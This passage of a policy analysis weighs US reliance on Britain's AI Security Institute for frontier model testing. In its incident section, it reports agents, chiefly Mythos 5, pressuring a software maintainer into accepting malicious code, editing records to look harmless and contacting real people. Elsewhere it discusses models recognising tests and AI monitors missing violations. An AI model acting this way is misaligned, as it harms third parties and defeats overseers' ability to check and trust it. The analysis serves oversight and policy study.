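The developer could tell Washington about a serious problem directly, and since the June export controls, American companies have had a strong reason not to hide one from the Commerce Department. But officials would then be relying on the company's judgement of how serious the problem was, and they want independent tests so that they don't have to.

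### Losing access or money

The White House's September request showed how quickly British access can end. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the request became public, and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called the news of that decision "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He calls any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

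If McBride is right, the US government should not plan on having British results in 2029. His account of Washington's motives fits the official explanation that the developers are American companies. But the reversal after 17 days and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November count somewhat against his forecast.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". The Next Web was less concerned, suggesting that the decision might be a one-off rather than a policy. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI has clearly resumed giving AISI unreleased models, but there is no equally clear public case of Anthropic doing so.

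Unusually, the US government largely controls this risk, since it could itself stop the supply of foreign evaluations. However, a developer could also withdraw from testing on its own, and no American rule would prevent that.

AISI's funding looks safer for now. The Prime Minister's Office said the November 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much of this would go to AISI. A later government could cut AISI's share or close the institute without repealing any law, and an American agency that had let its own laboratory work lapse would then need years to rebuild it.

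### AISI's testing incident

Each additional organisation with access to a powerful model increases the risk of a security failure. If two organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent.

AISI had such a failure in July 2026, while using seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

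In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

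AISI published the number of runs and actions, from which one can work out the split between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 per cent of its runs. This is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions came from one agent pursuing a single line of activity. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going outside the exercise. But it sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

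AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The maintainer had already refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI contacted the people and organisations affected, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. It also promised:

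- tighter limits on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test
- monitoring that can block an agent's actions while a test is running
- checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way
- an audit of past tests for similar behaviour

By October, AISI had published an update on its security changes, which acknowledged that work remained.

In its account of the incidents, AISI blames its own settings and admits that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It therefore seems unlikely to have taken part in a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, which is what some commentators suspected, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service.

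The incident is good evidence that an outside tester can cause an accident, but weaker evidence against foreign testers in particular. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face the same month. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. An American tester using the same settings would probably have had the same problem.

AISI's nationality matters more after an accident. Congress can summon CAISI's director and change CAISI's budget, but it cannot make AISI improve its monitoring. An American victim might also struggle to get compensation, because foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts.

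Theft is another risk. AISI normally uses closed models on the developers' own servers, so a thief who broke into AISI would probably not find the weights, but might find unpublished ways around safeguards or a login for a model with its filters switched off. AISI's agreements with other countries could expose such information more widely. For example, UK AISI says it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute. That does not mean it shares developers' secrets, but the US government would want to know what AISI can and cannot share.

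### Leverage over American companies

American companies could come to need a favourable British test result to reassure customers or satisfy other governments. British ministers could then ask for something in return, such as a new office in London or a softer position on a tax dispute. They would also know about weaknesses in the companies' products that competitors and investors did not.

Some Americans distrust British regulation. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech. Those rules have little to do with whether a model can break into a network, but an American who believes that Britain uses safety laws to control American websites has some reason to doubt that it would keep AI testing separate.

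British diplomacy gives that concern some support. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, whose aims would include independent checks on developers. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for the group to discuss. It will therefore be helping to promote a British policy while producing technical findings, and American officials who dislike the policy may discount the findings.

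So far, AISI is not publicly known to have used a test result to extract a concession from a company. It has no power to fine a developer or delay a release, and a company that felt threatened could stop cooperating. The pressure in 2026 came from American officials, who restricted what companies could show AISI.

Companies may also worry about their commercial secrets. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote a letter objecting to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information. Clifford does not run AISI, and Onwurah did not accuse him of passing anything on. But OpenAI or Google could reasonably ask how well the British government separates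 its AI bodies from their competitors.

### Whether British results discourage American spending

Congress has less reason to pay for American testing if Britain will do it anyway. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, argued that when allies share the benefit of defence spending, each has an incentive to spend less as the others spend more. Olson and Zeckhauser expected large countries to pay more than their share and small ones to take advantage. In AI testing, the United States may be taking advantage of its smaller ally, since CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

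The budgets alone don't prove this. Congress may have given CAISI little money because members disliked regulation, had other priorities, or expected the NSA to do the work. There is no public evidence that anyone voted against money for CAISI because AISI existed. The theory also applies best to benefits that everyone shares, but many of AISI's most useful results are confidential.

British testing could even make members of Congress more willing to spend. Supporters of a bigger American budget could easily cite Brundage's observation that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The administration also began building a classified testing process in June 2026, when AISI was already well established. The argument about Congress is therefore plausible but has the weakest evidence of the six.

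### Second opinions and AISI's warning to the prime minister

One reason to use British results despite the risks is that few people can test frontier models well, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries. If AISI's specialists spend five months building a cyber range, CAISI's can spend those months on something else, provided the two bodies tell each other what they are building.

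AISI is also further from American politics. Nobody in the White House can edit its findings, and its director does not need the commerce secretary's approval to publish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it, but it still faces political pressure. It answers to a prime minister with his own AI campaign, and it needs American permission to see the models. Even so, British and American politicians will often want different things, so they are less likely to both soften the same result.

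A second opinion is also worth less if both testers can make the same mistake, and AISI has given reasons to worry about that. On 29 November 2026, its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

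The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) summarises the letter's figures. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85 per cent of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When AISI used the model to monitor another AI system, it missed 19 per cent of known violations, and 51 per cent when it could read the other system's written reasoning. At Anthropic, automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, of which people read only about 50.

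If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it can fool AISI and CAISI alike. Suppose each body misses 30 per cent of dangerous behaviours, and two-thirds of those misses, or 20 per cent of all dangerous behaviours, are cases in which the model would fool any tester. Each body then misses one in eight of the remaining behaviours by its own error. The chance that both miss a danger is:

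0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

Adding AISI's test would cut the risk of missing a danger from 30 per cent to 21 per cent. If the two tests' errors were independent, the risk would fall to 9 per cent. The second test is still worth having, but two reassuring results may be much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

The letter also weakens one objection to depending on AISI. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, so American officials could read its warning without a sharing agreement. Publication works well for general conclusions like those in the letter, but not for a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

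### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators have a more developed practice for using foreign assessments. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying authority remains responsible for that decision. The WHO distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which one authority accepts another's decision as its own.

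Under a recognition procedure that began in January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator can in some cases decide on a medicine within 60 days if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved it. The FDA in turn uses European inspectors' reports on medicine factories, after checking that each country's inspectorate meets its requirements.

The factory inspections are a useful model for CAISI. Its staff could examine AISI's methods, security and records once a year, then rely on individual results without repeating every test. Under the WHO's definition, American officials would still make the decision and answer for it, which also addresses the fear of handing an American decision to the UK.

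Unlike a drug regulator, however, AISI cannot offer companies approval in exchange for access. A drug company has to give a regulator its trial data to get permission to sell, and it often agrees to let regulators exchange full assessments because that speeds up approval. An AI developer gains no right to sell its model by letting AISI send test results to CAISI.

Medicines also change less than AI models. The WHO advises a relying authority to make sure that its product is essentially the same as the one the other authority assessed. For a tablet, this mostly means comparing the ingredients, manufacturing process and factory, and the original assessment may be useful for years. An AI developer, however, can change a model's filters the day after a test or release a later checkpoint under the same name, and a test of a frontier model may be out of date within months.

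### Originator control in intelligence sharing

Intelligence agencies, which have more experience with secrets, usually let the agency that supplies information control what the recipient does with it. Executive Order 13526, the main American order on classified information, lets an agency require others to get its permission before passing on its material. Similarly, the 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on intercepted communications requires each government to get the other's agreement before dealing with third parties on the subject.

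That agreement also makes exchange the normal practice, which would suit AI testing. Exceptions are allowed only when one government requests them and the other agrees, and both promised to keep them to a minimum. If AISI and CAISI had similar terms, a British tester would send results to Washington by default and would need a reason to withhold one.

The 1946 agreement also bars either government from giving the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other government consents. A similar rule could reassure developers that their rivals would not benefit from tests of their models.

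But in AI testing it is unclear who counts as the originator. AISI writes the finding, while the developer owns the model and sets the terms for using it. An intelligence agency usually collects information without its target's permission, so the target cannot forbid it from sharing that information with an ally, but AISI needs the developer's permission to test. An intelligence-style agreement between the two governments would therefore not release AISI from its contracts with developers.

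Strict control over test results could also defeat the purpose of testing. Unlike intelligence, which often loses its value when more people know it, a warning about a model that can hack may be useless until hospitals and software companies hear it. If AISI could veto further use of its findings, CAISI might be unable to warn the people at risk.

Governments cannot always keep a promise to protect an ally's secrets. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would break that promise and damage intelligence sharing. The court ruled against him partly because an American judge had already made similar findings public. A developer would want to know how British courts and parliamentary committees might treat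 its secrets, even if AISI had promised to protect them.

### Building American capacity

The most direct remedy is for the US government to do more of its own testing. Raising CAISI's budget to AISI's level would cost about $70 million a year. The money would not immediately provide experienced staff or laboratory results, but it would let CAISI start on the subjects where British work is hardest to replace.

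The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres are independent organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on developers' money.

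This would give the US government a second opinion that a foreign minister could not block, and it could begin sooner than a new agency. But the centres rely on the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of American politics than AISI is. The proposal also concerns the June executive order, which covers hacking but not biology or loss of control, the subjects on which the US government would most miss AISI.

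The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive covered models early. Clear criteria could settle whether AISI is eligible.

### Written sharing terms

A written agreement would cost much less and could come sooner. It would need to cover at least:

- which American officials may receive a British finding, and how quickly
- what AISI must tell them when a contract stops it from sharing the details
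- who may pass the finding on, and to whom
- how quickly each government must report a testing accident

The second item would solve much of the problem of silence. AISI could send a short notice saying which subjects it had tested and whether it was withholding anything important. If it was, Washington would know to question the developer, without AISI having to describe the weakness. The developer would still have to agree to such notices, because even disclosing that something is being withheld reveals a good deal.

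CAISI could use its own testing agreements to ask each company to let AISI share results with named American officials. A company that had refused AISI might find it harder to refuse its own government, especially after the events of 2026.

An agreement would not guarantee AISI's access or funding, and the White House could still ask developers to stop sharing. But the agreement could require notice and a date for reviewing the decision, giving CAISI time to arrange other tests.

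### Mandatory testing

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks voluntary access is the underlying flaw. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, he wrote that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the Substack writer oliritchie, argues that Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules depended heavily on hypothetical dangers that models like Mythos have since made real. Onwurah has also asked the government whether it still thinks voluntary commitments are enough.

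Newton-Rex is right that goodwill is a weak basis for public safety. A British testing law would make AISI's access more dependable, which would also help Washington if AISI could share the results. But the law would make the fear of British leverage much more reasonable, because a British official could then keep an American product off the British market. The White House might respond by forbidding companies to comply before American agencies had finished their own tests. A developer caught between the two governments could delay its British release.

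An American requirement could cover models that companies use only internally in California, which a British law could hardly reach. It would reduce the US government's dependence on both AISI and companies' goodwill, and it could apply before heavy internal use begins. It would probably need an act of Congress, since the June order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Its benefits would depend on giving the testers enough money and protecting their findings from political editing. The same law could settle whether American testers may exchange results with AISI, and forbid developers to write contracts that prevent such exchanges.
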